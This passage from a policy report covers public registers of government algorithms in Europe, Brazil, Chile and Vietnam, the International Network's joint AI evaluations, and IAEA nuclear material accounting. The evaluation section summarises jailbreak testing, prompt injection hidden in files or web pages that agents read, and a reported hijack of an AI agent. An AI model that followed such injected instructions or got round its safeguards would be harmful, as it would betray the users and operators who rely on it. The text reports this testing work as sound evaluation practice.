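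The security objection is strongest for fraud detection, because tax cheats can avoid the warning signs that a tax office publishes. The Dutch government raised this problem in a later letter to the Tweede Kamer and offered a partial remedy. An agency can publish an entry without the sensitive indicators, but must be able to justify anything it withholds. The justice and asylum ministries keep an internal record of exceptional cases. Customs has as good a reason for secrecy as most agencies, since smugglers could exploit details of how it selects cargo, but it still published descriptions of all 48 algorithms it had identified. The objection therefore seems to justify omitting some details, but only rarely a whole entry. The EU's closed section withholds much more. The EU could publish the number of hidden systems for each authority without revealing much about them.

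The EU asks providers of high-risk systems only for a "basic and concise" description of the data and logic, and doesn't ask for source code or the trained model. Companies worry about trade secrets, but a competitor would learn little from this description that it couldn't get from a sales brochure. The instructions for use reveal more, but the company already gives those to its customers. Public bodies may find the British form harder to complete, because its technical part requires information that a supplier may refuse to hand over. They can avoid this dispute by requiring disclosure in the purchase contract.

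Outdated entries are the most practical problem. An agency may retrain a model or stop using it and leave the old description online. The EU requires registrants to keep their information up to date, and the Dutch register shows when each entry was last changed, but neither measure proves that an entry is still accurate. The Dutch dashboard marks one municipality, Drimmelen, as having published on the register but lists zero entries for it, perhaps because it withdrew them. A yearly confirmation, with a visible warning on unconfirmed entries, would be cheap to run and would show readers which descriptions they can still rely on.

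## Registers in Brazil, Chile and Vietnam

Brazil's courts must register every AI system they use, while Chile only recommends that public bodies do so. In both countries, the authority that set the policy also looked for systems missing from the register. The results are more reliable than most European estimates because they are based on comparing the entries with systems that officials had admitted to using.

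### Brazil: a binding rule for the courts

The National Council of Justice (CNJ) oversees the administration of Brazil's courts. The CNJ's *Resolução nº 615, de 11 de março de 2025* (2025) requires courts to record, classify and audit their AI. It took effect 120 days after publication and gave courts 12 months from publication to make existing systems comply. It doesn't cover ministries, but it does require companies that supply AI to the courts to obey Brazilian law and court rulings, keep the courts' information confidential and be able to show that they meet security standards.

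A court first uses a list in the annex to give each system a risk class. Tools that weigh evidence, judge whether facts amount to a crime or reach conclusions about how the law applies to a case are high-risk. Tools that transcribe hearings, summarise documents or draft text under a judge's supervision are low-risk. The resolution bans a few uses, such as reading people's emotions from biometric data.

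Drafting is hard to separate from deciding, because a judge can ask the same chatbot to tidy a paragraph and then to say who should win the case. The court chooses the class itself, but a national committee on AI in the judiciary can change it, either on its own initiative or after a request that gives reasons.

Next, the court enters the system in Sinapses, a national platform. The court must register a low-risk system before putting it into use, and state the system's purpose and whether the court built or bought it. It must register a high-risk system before development starts, update the entry with each major version and add a public summary of an assessment of the system's impact on people's fundamental rights. The CNJ must publish a plain-language list of all systems and their risk classes, and review it at least once a year.

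Another requirement worth copying is that any electronic case system that uses AI must list on its main screen the models it runs, with their versions and Sinapses codes. This lets a lawyer go straight from the tool to the tool's register entry, which is rarely possible with European registers.

High-risk systems need regular audits. The committee sets the method and the deadlines for fixing faults, and it can order an outside audit. If there are signs of a rights violation, the bar association and public prosecutors can read the impact assessment and ask the committee to consider an audit. Courts must report harmful incidents to the committee within 72 hours of identifying them.

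Enforcement is weak. The committee monitors compliance "without disciplinary character", though it can refer a breach to another authority. The bar, prosecutors, public defenders and civil society have seats on the committee but no votes, so the judiciary largely supervises itself.

### What the courts have registered

Sinapses began as a tool for developers. According to Rondônia no Ar, it became a national platform in 2018, and analysts from the Rondônia state court helped adapt it. Courts can use it to store, train and test models and share them with each other. According to the CNJ's *Plataforma Sinapses / Inteligência Artificial*, users must request access through a form, so the public depends on the separate list that the CNJ must publish.

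In late 2025 the CNJ asked courts about their AI projects. Its *Mapeamento de Projetos e Iniciativas de Inteligência Artificial no Poder Judiciário Nacional* (2025) counted 157 projects in 43 courts, 92 of them already in regular use. Courts had registered 51 of the 157, about a third. They planned to register another 42 soon, had no intention of registering 21, and described 24 as incompatible with Sinapses or outside its scope. The published answers do not account for the other 19.

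The gap is partly excusable because the 12-month transition had not yet ended. But an earlier CNJ order had already made Sinapses the central platform for the courts' AI, so registration was not new. The transition also doesn't excuse a plan never to register.

Courts rated 108 projects as low-risk, six as high-risk and one as "medium" risk, a class that the resolution doesn't contain. They had not assessed another 40. Only two projects had an impact assessment listed among their documents, so at least four of the six high-risk ones apparently had none yet.

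The CNJ's *Ata n. 2429823* (2025), the minutes of a committee meeting on December 5, reports 55 registered projects and describes courts' engagement with the platform as low. Even a complete list of projects would omit some AI use. The minutes report that 20% of licensing arrangements were personal accounts, free or paid. Judges who subscribe to a chatbot themselves must tell their court, which informs the committee, but disclosure depends on the judges' honesty.

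The committee's remedy is "Sinapses 2.0", a catalogue of systems that courts have built, bought or borrowed, with information on how each court governs its AI. It had a technical team and a budget by December 2025. Separating the catalogue from the developers' tool makes sense, because a court that rents a commercial chatbot has no model to upload. The committee also wants to replace the yearly surveys with continuous updates. That seems a mistake, because the survey revealed the missing entries, which can't be found by checking the register alone. An earlier proposal, recorded in the CNJ's *Ata n. 2395889* (2025), would have courts describe their AI systems on their own websites, where people involved in a case are more likely to look.

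### Bill 2338/2023

Brazil's general AI bill would extend some of these duties beyond the courts. It would sort systems by risk, ban abusive practices, give people a right to an explanation of automated decisions and put an authority in charge of enforcement, according to TNOnline's *Câmara vai votar a IA, diz Motta; expectativa é apresentar o relatório*. The Senate's version would also create a public database of high-risk systems and have the data protection authority coordinate the sector regulators. Hospitals and banks could then have to register their systems, a duty that now applies only to courts.

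The bill has been stuck in the Chamber of Deputies since March 2025. In May 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, expected a committee report on June 9. By July Congress had postponed the vote until after the elections, as Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported. On November 5 the committee was still waiting for its rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, to deliver his opinion, according to The Rio Times' *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (2026).

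Deputies are expected to change the text, which would send it back to the Senate. Most of the Senate's version would apply only 730 days after publication, so even if the law were published in January 2027, Brazil would not have the database until 2029. A separate proposal, bill 846/2026, covers AI in the public sector, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026). It could create a register of government systems sooner if the main bill remains stalled.

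Money may also be short. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) reports that Brazil's national AI plan commits about US$4.25 billion through 2028, with less than 0.5% for oversight and governance. That is at most about US$21 million for all such work.

### Chile: a university started the list

GobLab, a lab at Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez, began looking for public-sector algorithms in Chile before the state did. Its director, Hermosilla (2026), reports in *Transparencia algorítmica y derecho de acceso a la información* that the lab filed freedom of information requests about seven automated systems in 2019 and got complete information on only one. In 2021 it studied the public sector with the Transparency Council (Consejo para la Transparencia), which oversees Chile's freedom of information law. Their report, *Transparencia algorítmica en el sector público*, covered simple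 step-by-step algorithms as well as AI. Of the systems it found, 78% used personal data, and 80% had no information on the responsible body's website.

GobLab publishes its findings in an online repository of public algorithms. It has also worked with agencies to assess more than a dozen of their systems for bias and transparency, and has published summaries of the results. A university can list a system without waiting for a ministry to volunteer it, but it has no power to make anyone supply details, and its list may shrink or go out of date when a grant ends.

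Outside counts also vary widely by source. Galdon Clavell and Magaard cite 234 known public-sector algorithms in Latin America, while Colombia's Universidad de los Andes (2025) has documented more than 1,000 AI systems in the public sectors of 27 Latin American and Caribbean countries.

In August 2024, the Transparency Council recommended that public bodies describe their automated decision systems on their transparency pages. The recommendation covers any system that affects fundamental rights or access to services and benefits, whether or not it uses AI. An entry should explain the system's purpose, how it works, how it contributes to decisions, what personal data it uses, whether it profiles people and how to complain. Public bodies should update the information at least monthly.

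As a check, the council then wrote to 1,254 public bodies in March 2025. That September, its staff posed as members of the public and sent information requests to 18 central government bodies that seemed to use such systems. They also looked at the transparency pages. The results are in Consejo para la Transparencia's *Evaluación Transparencia Algorítmica* (2026).

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Letter to 1,254 public bodies | 20 central government bodies said they used automated decision systems |
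| Search for the new section on transparency pages | 10 bodies had it, and 3 of them listed systems |
| Information requests to 18 bodies | 10 reported a total of 14 systems, one no longer in use |

The three bodies that published had listed six of the 13 systems in use. The algorithm that assigns school places was not listed, although the council had used it as an example of why families need such information.

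The agricultural development institute replied that it did not know whether it had an automated system. The science ministry could find no documents about its data robot, because the minister's office that built it had left in March 2022. Two branches of the health ministry each referred the request to the other. Two agencies withheld technical details, saying that publishing them would hamper inspections. An office that can't describe its system to the council would also struggle to explain a decision to the person it affected.

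Chile's general AI bill has stalled, so publication remains voluntary. Congress could make registration compulsory in a short separate law, since the council has already written the form and tested compliance. The *Memoria Institucional* of the science ministry (MinCiencia), an account of its work under President Gabriel Boric, has chapters on both the general bill and a public algorithms project.

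### Vietnam: notification by companies

Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence took effect on March 1, 2026, and sorts systems into high, medium and low risk. Providers classify their own systems and must notify the Ministry of Science and Technology through an online portal before a high- or medium-risk system goes into use. The law also provides for a national database of AI systems.

This is closer to the EU's market register than to the Chilean pages. A notification helps the ministry even if nobody else sees it, but a hospital choosing software benefits only from what the ministry publishes. A provider that rates its product low-risk doesn't have to notify the ministry. The EU avoided this gap by still requiring registration for systems whose providers claim an exemption.

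### A register that five people could run

The illustrative design below combines the more useful features of these registers. Its ministry, supplier, system and workload figures are invented. It assumes a middle-income country with 300 public bodies that use about 600 systems in total and add 150 a year. The country has an electronic record of government payments, and each of the register's staff works 1,600 hours a year.

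Every public body, and any company acting for one, registers software that makes, ranks or recommends decisions about a person's benefits, taxes, health care, schooling, job, licence or liberty. Like the Chilean rule, the requirement covers simple algorithms, which avoids arguments about what counts as AI. A body with no such software signs a statement confirming this, so that readers can distinguish it from a body that has not yet reported. Private companies' own systems are excluded at first because five people could not check a whole market.

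**What an entry contains.** Each entry has 12 fields, filled in here for an invented tool that screens applications for a housing allowance.

| Field | Sample entry (invented) |
|---|---|
| 1. Number and status | 0212, in use |
| 2. Responsible office | Housing Allowance Office, Ministry of Social Support; the head of the office signs the entry |
| 3. Purpose | Selects applications for staff to check by hand before payment |
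| 4. People affected | 180,000 applicants a year, of whom the tool flags 9,000 |
| 5. Role in the decision | Recommends a check; a caseworker decides and can dismiss the flag |
| 6. Type of system | Statistical scoring model, version 3.1; not built on a general-purpose AI model |
| 7. Data | Income, rent, household size, past claims and tax records |
| 8. Supplier and payments | Norvane Data, contract 2025-0417, US$210,000 paid so far |
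| 9. Risk class and reason | High, because a flag can delay money that a household needs for rent |
| 10. Latest test | March 2026: staff found errors in 140 of 500 flagged applications and 20 of 500 unflagged ones, both chosen at random |
| 11. Explanation and appeal | The decision letter gives the register number and the reason for the check; applicants have 30 days to appeal |
| 12. Dates and incidents | In use since June 2025; confirmed March 2026; next confirmation due March 2027. In January 2026 faulty tax data led to 312 wrong flags, which staff cleared in nine days |

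Field 10 is the most valuable. The test found errors in 28% of flagged applications, so about 6,480 households a year wait for a check that finds nothing wrong. It also found errors in 4% of unflagged applications, which implies about 6,840 undetected errors among the 171,000 applications that the tool doesn't flag. The tool finds roughly 2,520 of 9,360 errors, or 27%. A journalist could work this out from the entry, and the minister might then reconsider the contract.

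Agencies will be tempted to leave that field vague. Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe an audit of a Latin American system that scored 3.9 million children for welfare risk. The auditors found that the system in practice detected poverty, but their report, delivered in March 2020, was never released. An agency that has not tested its system should have to write "none" in the field.

Before the treasury pays the first invoice on a software contract worth more than US$10,000, the buyer gives a register number or signs a statement that the software is outside the register's scope. Each month the register's staff compare new payments with the register to find missing entries, and query anything that looks wrong.

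In Chile, a payment check could have found four or five of the seven systems that were in use but had no register entry. The Transparency Council obtained details of outside contracts for four of them, and the public health insurer named a supplier for a fifth. The smallest of these contracts was worth 55.2 million pesos (about US$58,000), well above the threshold. The staff would have to search payments as well as tenders, because Chilean bodies awarded some of the contracts directly. They would also have to ask what each contract covers, since one paid for the upkeep of 15 information systems.

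Payments reveal much less about software that agencies write themselves. Brazilian courts had developed 99 of their 157 projects without outside partners. The register therefore also needs a yearly survey like Brazil's and a few anonymous information requests like Chile's.

Each body confirms its entries by March 31 every year and corrects them within 30 days of a significant change. It reports incidents within 72 hours, as Brazilian courts must. On April 1, the website automatically marks any unconfirmed entry. Monthly updates like Chile's would probably lead to many hurried confirmations that nothing had changed.

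A public body that ignores a notice for 60 days may not use the system to refuse, reduce or delay anything until it registers. This penalty gives the responsible manager a strong reason to act, and people keep their benefits in the meantime. A fine would only move money from one public budget to another. The notice period is fairly long because suspending a fraud check can let fraud through. The penalty needs a law, but the treasury could probably introduce the payment rule by itself.

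**Yearly hours.** The table shows a normal year, once the register is full.

| Task | Assumption | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Check new entries | 150 entries, 8 hours each | 1,200 |
| Check yearly confirmations | 600 entries, 1 hour each | 600 |
| Review software payments | 1,500 payments, half an hour each | 750 |
| Follow up suspicious payments | 200 cases, 3 hours each | 600 |
| Examine selected systems in depth | 30 systems, 40 hours each | 1,200 |
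| Answer complaints and questions | 400 cases, 2 hours each | 800 |
| Help public bodies | 300 bodies, 3 hours each | 900 |
| Maintain the website and data | – | 700 |
| Survey, penalties and management | – | 650 |
| **Total** | | **7,400** |

Five people provide 8,000 hours, which leaves 600 in reserve. If checking a new entry took 12 hours instead of eight, the reserve would be gone. The 40-hour examinations would be much shallower than a full audit, so the office would need money to hire outside auditors for the worst cases.

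The public bodies would also spend a total of 4,200 hours a year, or an average of 14 hours each, if a new entry takes 20 hours and a confirmation takes two. A body with no inventory would need far longer in its first year.

Checking all 600 systems at once would take 4,800 hours and push the total workload well past what five people can do. In its first years, the register could instead admit about 200 systems a year, starting with those used in benefits, health care and policing.

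## The International Network: joint testing and access to models

The few people who run a country's register of the AI systems it uses can't also test the models inside those systems. Few governments can afford to do all of that testing alone, so the ten members of the International Network share some of it. They are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Since 2024 they have run three joint tests and written some common guidance. Membership doesn't include access to unreleased models, which each institute must arrange with the developers. In September 2026 even the British institute's access came into doubt.

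### Who belongs, and on what terms

The members met in San Diego in early December 2025, alongside the AI research conference NeurIPS, and confirmed a new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK became coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out some principles the members agreed on. Testers should decide what an evaluation is for before they run it, report enough of the method for others to repeat it, and consider different languages and cultures.

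Members of the network met in Seoul in July 2026 and presented their first guidance document. It covers choosing benchmarks, keeping results comparable, drawing out a model's full abilities and finding bugs. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) also describes a French paper for testers with limited money, time and staff. The French paper advises them to identify which decision a result would inform and what result would change that decision, then start with light tests.

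The network has published no entry requirements. A new member presumably needs the agreement of the existing ones. It doesn't have to be a body set up only to test and study AI, since the EU's representative, the AI Office, is a regulator. In their mission statement, the members of what was then called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes planned to share research and test results "as appropriate" and in line with their own mandates.

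Kenya is the only middle-income member. The network has no member from Latin America or South Asia, and China is not a member. Germany and Italy signed the 2024 statement of intent but have no seats of their own. Members don't always attend meetings. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2025) did not list Kenya among those at the July 2025 meeting in Vancouver, although Kenyan staff had worked on the joint test that the network published for that meeting.

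### Three joint tests

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B | Two agents for fraud and data leaks, two for hacking, all unnamed |
| Languages | 14, in one of three benchmarks | 10 | 9, for fraud and data leaks |
| Tasks | School maths, reading comprehension, multilingual questions | Up to 699 prompts per language on five kinds of harm; two hacking benchmarks | 156 fraud and leak tasks per language; 119 hacking tasks |
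| Ran models | US, UK, Singapore | Singapore, Japan, Australia, UK | Singapore, France, South Korea, UK, EU, Australia |
| Other named participants | None | Canada, France, Kenya, South Korea, EU, US | Canada, Japan, Kenya |

The 2024 pilot checked whether three institutes would get the same score for the same model, and their scores differed. On school maths, Singapore first measured 89.9%, the UK 94.8% and the US 96.4%, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. The teams compared their code and transcripts and traced the gap to how the software picked the final answer out of the model's text and how long an answer could be. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

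The teams' scores on the reading test differed, but not because of a bug. The US team had the model reason step by step and spent extra time refining detailed instructions. It scored 82.7, against 77.5 for Singapore and 73.3 for the UK, whose instructions were basic. Published scores therefore need to be accompanied by the settings used to produce them.

For the February 2025 test, the network's members translated more than 6,000 prompts covering privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to ignore its safeguards. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how Singapore ran the prompts on both models and used a third model to judge the answers. Native speakers then checked the answers and accepted an average of 85.1% of one model's and 73.7% of the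 other's.

The same exercise included a hacking strand, in which the UK ran Mistral Large on 40 agent tasks and more than 130,000 shorter prompts. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) gives no scores for this strand but reports that agreeing on prompts beforehand saved time afterwards.

The July 2025 exercise moved from testing chatbots to testing agents. Some tasks were plainly criminal, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless but had a malicious instruction hidden in a file or web page that the agent would read. A third group was easy to mishandle. For example, an agent told to post tweets from a file had to notice that one contained a password. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports average pass rates of about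 46% for a large closed model and 23% for a smaller open-weight one.

Those figures count incompetence as well as dangerous behaviour. An agent that failed a harmless task because it couldn't use the tools also got a "fail", and about 30% of the harmless tasks in English ended that way. The samples were also small. With 156 tasks, chance alone could move a 46% pass rate by about eight points in either direction.

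The hacking strand of that exercise is the most useful for anyone planning a budget. The UK, the EU and Australia gave two open models 40 professional-level tasks and 79 others, and varied the settings one at a time. Most settings made little difference. One model solved 45 of the 79 tasks on some attempts but not on others, so a single attempt would have been misleading, but the uncertainty stopped shrinking after about five attempts. Raising the amount of text an agent could process from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (word fragments) hardly improved the results. Newer agents can work productively for much longer, so they would probably gain more from extra tokens, but a small institute can use the same method to find out when more spending stops improving its results.

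*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) uses the published reports of three joint exercises to compare what each institute did. In every exercise, the institutes that led also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. The reports record no model runs by Canada or Kenya in any of the three, so national income can't fully explain who ran the models. The reports may leave out some of the work, and they don't show whether either country wanted a larger role. Still, a team that only translates prompts and marks answers can't repeat the test on its own.

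Adan and colleagues found no later exercise by the whole network. Singapore and South Korea continued on their own with a test of office agents, which Baek and colleagues describe as a follow-up to the 2025 work.

### What went wrong outside English

In the chatbot test, safeguards were usually a little weaker in other languages than in English, but no language fell more than about 15% below it. Safeguards were weakest against jailbreaks. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model handled only about half of them acceptably, so the problem isn't confined to languages with little training data. On privacy, English did worse than several other languages. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), an industry brief that cites the network's work, adds that attackers can exploit such gaps by mixing languages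 or changing the script.

The choice of model often mattered more than the language. In Kiswahili, the two chatbots differed by up to 31 percentage points in some categories. Among the agents, the larger model beat the smaller one in every language, and results were not consistently best in English. A ministry buying a chatbot for Kiswahili speakers would learn more from comparing products in Kiswahili than from general findings about African languages.

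Translation also caused errors. One prompt asked for help that would infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. Canada's reviewers, judging the Cantonese answers by Canadian law, pointed out that the copyright had expired there in 2016. In the agent test, software tools sometimes failed because a translator had changed a name in the task but not in the tool that had to recognise it.

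#### Human and automated graders

In the chatbot test, the judge model's ratings differed from those of human reviewers on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. The rate was between 6% and 9% in Farsi, French and Korean, and 5% or less in the other four languages, including Kiswahili. The most common disagreements were over answers that opened with a warning but then gave harmful help. One user had a lock of a named person's hair and asked whether it could be used for a DNA test. The chatbot explained the practicalities and advised consulting a lawyer. The judge model rated the answer acceptable because it included that advice, but the human reviewer rejected the answer.

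Agents were harder to mark. Depending on the language, one judge disagreed with the humans on 15% to 36% of tasks and the other on 23% to 41%. At 41%, the judge and the humans would disagree on about 64 of 156 verdicts, too many to support a comparison between languages. Disagreement was generally highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kiswahili had been among the easier languages in the chatbot test, so a judge that works for one kind of test needs checking again for another.

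The judges were usually too lenient. One treated an instruction to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. The human reviewers were also fallible. They sometimes disagreed about the same record, and most languages had only a few reviewers.

India is not a member of the network, so no Indian institute supported the work in two of the three languages with the least reliable marking. Researchers outside the network have done some of the missing work. *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark for South Asian languages, had 18 bilingual reviewers check 3,000 answers that GPT-4o had already marked. Their agreement with the model was 0.64, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is decent but not good enough to drop the human check. The reviewers read only 5% of the answers, a sample that few institutes would find too expensive.

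### The access dispute of 2026

Developers let the British and American institutes test unreleased models under voluntary agreements. In July 2025 American testers found two unknown flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the testers combined these with a trick that hijacks the agent and, about half the time, could take control of the computer it was using. A company has good reason to want such flaws found, but it can end the agreement, and its home government can interfere.

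The British institute had tested Anthropic's Mythos and Fable before the United States imposed export controls on them with little warning. In June 2026 a peer told the House of Lords that President Trump had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to make both models unavailable to anyone who wasn't a US citizen (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The following month a House of Commons committee warned that the UK "may not be able to count even on its allies" for technology (covered in University of Oxford, *UK cannot rely on access to the world's most advanced AI*, 2026).

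In September the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that the institute had no access to Mythos 5.1, a newer version. Anthropic had given the model only to American organisations. But the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

On September 24, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until the US government had reviewed them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* traced the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. An American official said the policy applied to every new frontier model and that the government wanted to secure American systems first. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

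On October 12 Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models. He named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon, The Indian Express reported. Google was already taking part in the US government's voluntary process for pre-release access to Argon, according to Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet's most advanced model yet*. The reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, so the speech doesn't show whether the institute ever got Mythos 5.1. Narayan was confident about future access but said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

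Britain has the best-funded institute in the world, a close alliance with the United States and three years of work with the developers, but it still needed weeks of talks. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* traces them from a royal gathering of AI companies in Scotland to the UN General Assembly in New York. A small institute has much less to bargain with and would be unwise to build its work around pre-deployment access. If it signs an agreement with a developer, it should ask for a clause on what happens when the developer's government objects, such as a promise of access on the day of release.

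### What an institute can test without the developer's consent

Open-weight models are the safest choice for joint testing because, once an institute has downloaded one, nobody can withdraw it or change it between tests. The testers can also retrain it to stop refusing requests, without waiting for the developer to supply a version with weaker safeguards. The network used only open-weight models in its first two exercises.

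The cost of running an open model depends on its size. At the usual two bytes per parameter, Gemma 2 27B takes up 54 gigabytes and fits on one large graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. Llama 3.1 405B takes up 810 gigabytes and would need eleven such processors. The drawback of relying on open models is that the most capable models are usually closed.

**Public interfaces** let an institute test closed models in the form customers use. The institute needs only an account and some money, but it sees only the model's answers, and the developer can update the model during a test. The developer can also close the account of anyone who repeatedly makes dangerous requests. Free research credits are a poor basis for a permanent programme. Adan and colleagues reviewed the schemes that African evaluation projects had used and found that none renewed automatically. Paid access is safer,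 but governments can still cut it off, as happened when users outside the United States lost access to Mythos and Fable.

**Deployed products** combine a model with a company's own data, instructions and filters, any of which can fail. More than 80 people tried to make such products leak data in IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026). An institute needs consent from the product's local operator, such as a bank or ministry, or a legal power to test without it, because attacking a live service without authorisation is a crime in many countries. Governments can provide this authorisation by writing a right to test into their purchase contracts.

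All this testing happens after the developer has decided to release the model. It can reveal that a Kenyan bank's chatbot leaks account details, but it happens too late for Kenya to learn of a new hacking ability before criminals have it. To learn of such abilities earlier, most countries depend on what the British and American governments choose to tell them.

### What London and Washington could share

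*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) proposes that the two institutes consider whether each kind of information contains company secrets, and whether a leak would help someone build a stronger system or misuse an existing one. If the answer to both questions is clearly no, they would share the information with the whole network. If either answer is clearly yes, they would withhold it, though they might still give it to a trusted ally. They would decide unclear cases one by one.

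| Decision | Information |
|---|---|
| Share by default | Lessons on running an institute, research plans, standards for evaluation and risk management, testing software, definitions of an AI incident |
| Decide case by case | Early research, detailed test methods, risk forecasts, results of tests after release, results of pre-release tests once the model is out |
| Hold back | Results before release, access to unreleased models, trained models and other company secrets, reports of cyberattacks on AI companies |

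Sharing would save the other members from repeating work and spare companies from facing different demands in each country. The main risk is that developers would stop volunteering their models if their secrets spread. Leaks are more likely with ten members than with two, and a method for bringing out a model's dangerous abilities would work just as well for criminals. Thurnherr adds the less obvious risk that members who all adopt the same tests will all miss the same things. The 2024 pilot supports this, because the three teams found their errors only by running the same benchmark separately and comparing the results.

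The first row of the table is easy to defend, and members already do some of it. For example, anyone can use the British institute's testing software for free. But a country without access most needs a warning before release, which is in the last row. Thurnherr gives good reasons for holding that warning back, and the 2026 dispute has strengthened them. If Britain passed early results to eight other governments, Washington would have another reason to keep models from British testers.

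Sharing the results of pre-release tests once a model is out looks like the best change to push for. On release day, the institute that tested the model could send the other members a page listing the harms it tested for, how serious the findings were and which safeguards failed, without the prompts or methods. Canada's institute argues for something similar in its paper for the Seoul meeting, with openness about aims and methods but not about weapons data or jailbreaks. The developer would lose little, since its rivals could by then test the model themselves. India, Brazil and Malaysia are not members, so they would benefit only if the members also published the page.

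## The International Atomic Energy Agency and its national counterparts

OpenAI's Sam Altman and many others have suggested an AI body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) because it has a treaty and inspectors, which the International Network lacks. The agency, founded in 1957 and based in Vienna, has 180 member states. It checks that countries don't divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons, and it helps its members use nuclear technology in medicine, farming and power generation.

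The agency could do little of this without national bodies. Each country keeps accounts of its own uranium and plutonium, and the IAEA audits them. A country planning an AI institute can probably learn more from these national bodies than from the agency in Vienna, which debates about an "IAEA for AI" tend to focus on.

### Who keeps the books

The standard agreement between the agency and a country without nuclear weapons follows the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States Required* (1972), better known as INFCIRC/153. The agreement requires the country to run a state system of accounting, meaning a national authority and records that track all its nuclear material.

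The national authority divides the country's plants into "material balance areas", zones whose operators can measure everything that enters and leaves. Operators record what they receive, produce, ship and lose. They estimate how far off their measurements might be and periodically count everything on hand. The authority reports the stocks and changes to the IAEA. IAEA inspectors compare those reports with the plant's own records, count and weigh items, and send samples to a laboratory outside Vienna. Between visits, they rely on cameras and tamper-evident seals.

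INFCIRC/153 requires the agency to make full use of the national system and avoid duplicating its work, but also to take its own measurements. A competent national authority can therefore expect lighter inspection. The IAEA's glossary of nuclear safeguards lists the national system's technical capability among six factors that shape how the agency inspects a country. The glossary also explains how one plant's records are checked against another's. If the sender records 100 kg in a drum and the receiver measures 95 kg, someone must explain the difference.

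Under the agreement, the agency may ask only for the minimum information it needs and must protect commercial secrets. A government can require inspectors to study its most sensitive plant designs on its own premises. It can also object to individual inspectors, although repeated refusals may go to the agency's 35-country Board of Governors. Testers could examine an unreleased AI model on similar terms, at the developer's site and without taking a copy.

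For two decades the inspectors concentrated on what countries had declared. Then the agency found undeclared material and activities in some countries with full agreements, notably Iraq. Its members responded in 1997 with the additional protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access. By June 2025, 144 of the 191 states with nuclear safeguards agreements had the protocol in force, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). An EU statement to the board noted that the agency has concluded that all nuclear material in 75 states remains in peaceful use. Registers of AI systems can likewise miss undeclared systems when agencies draw up their own lists, as Dutch customs did.

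### A material balance with numbers

The central calculation is short:

Material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

This example uses an invented plant that makes reactor fuel from low-enriched uranium. The figures cover one year and are in kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction in reactors and bombs.

| Item | Kilograms |
|---|---|
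| Opening stock | 1,000 |
| Receipts | + 4,000 |
| Shipments, including measured waste | − 3,900 |
| Stock that should be there | 1,100 |
| Closing stock, as counted | 1,085 |
| **Unaccounted for** | **15** |

Whether 15 kg is alarming depends partly on measurement error. Uranium moves through such a plant as powder, pellets and scrap, so the books never balance exactly. The IAEA's glossary gives an expected error (one standard deviation) of 0.3% for fuel fabrication. For the 4,000 kg that passed through, that is 12 kg. Even if nothing were missing, measurement error would produce a gap of at least 15 kg, in either direction, in about one year in five.

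Inspectors also compare the missing amount with the "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material from which the agency can't rule out someone making a bomb. This is 8 kg for plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, and 75 kg of uranium-235 in low-enriched uranium, which would need further enrichment first. The missing 15 kg is a fifth of the threshold for low-enriched uranium and close to the expected error, so inspectors would check the records without accusing anyone of theft. A gap of 75 kg would be more than six times the expected error, too large to attribute to inaccurate measurement.

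A thief might take 15 kg every year. The agency can guard against this by adding up the gaps over several years. After five years the total is 75 kg, but the expected error grows only to about 27 kg because random errors partly cancel out. The total is then 2.8 times the expected error, which is hard to explain by chance. This method would not work with a scale that always reads slightly high, because its errors add up.

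This accounting works less well in big plants that handle dangerous material. The expected error for plutonium reprocessing is 1%, so a plant that separates 800 kg of plutonium a year would have an expected error of 8 kg, which is one significant quantity. Inspectors there can't rely on the yearly balance alone, so they also need cameras, seals and frequent checks.

### The safety regulator is a different job

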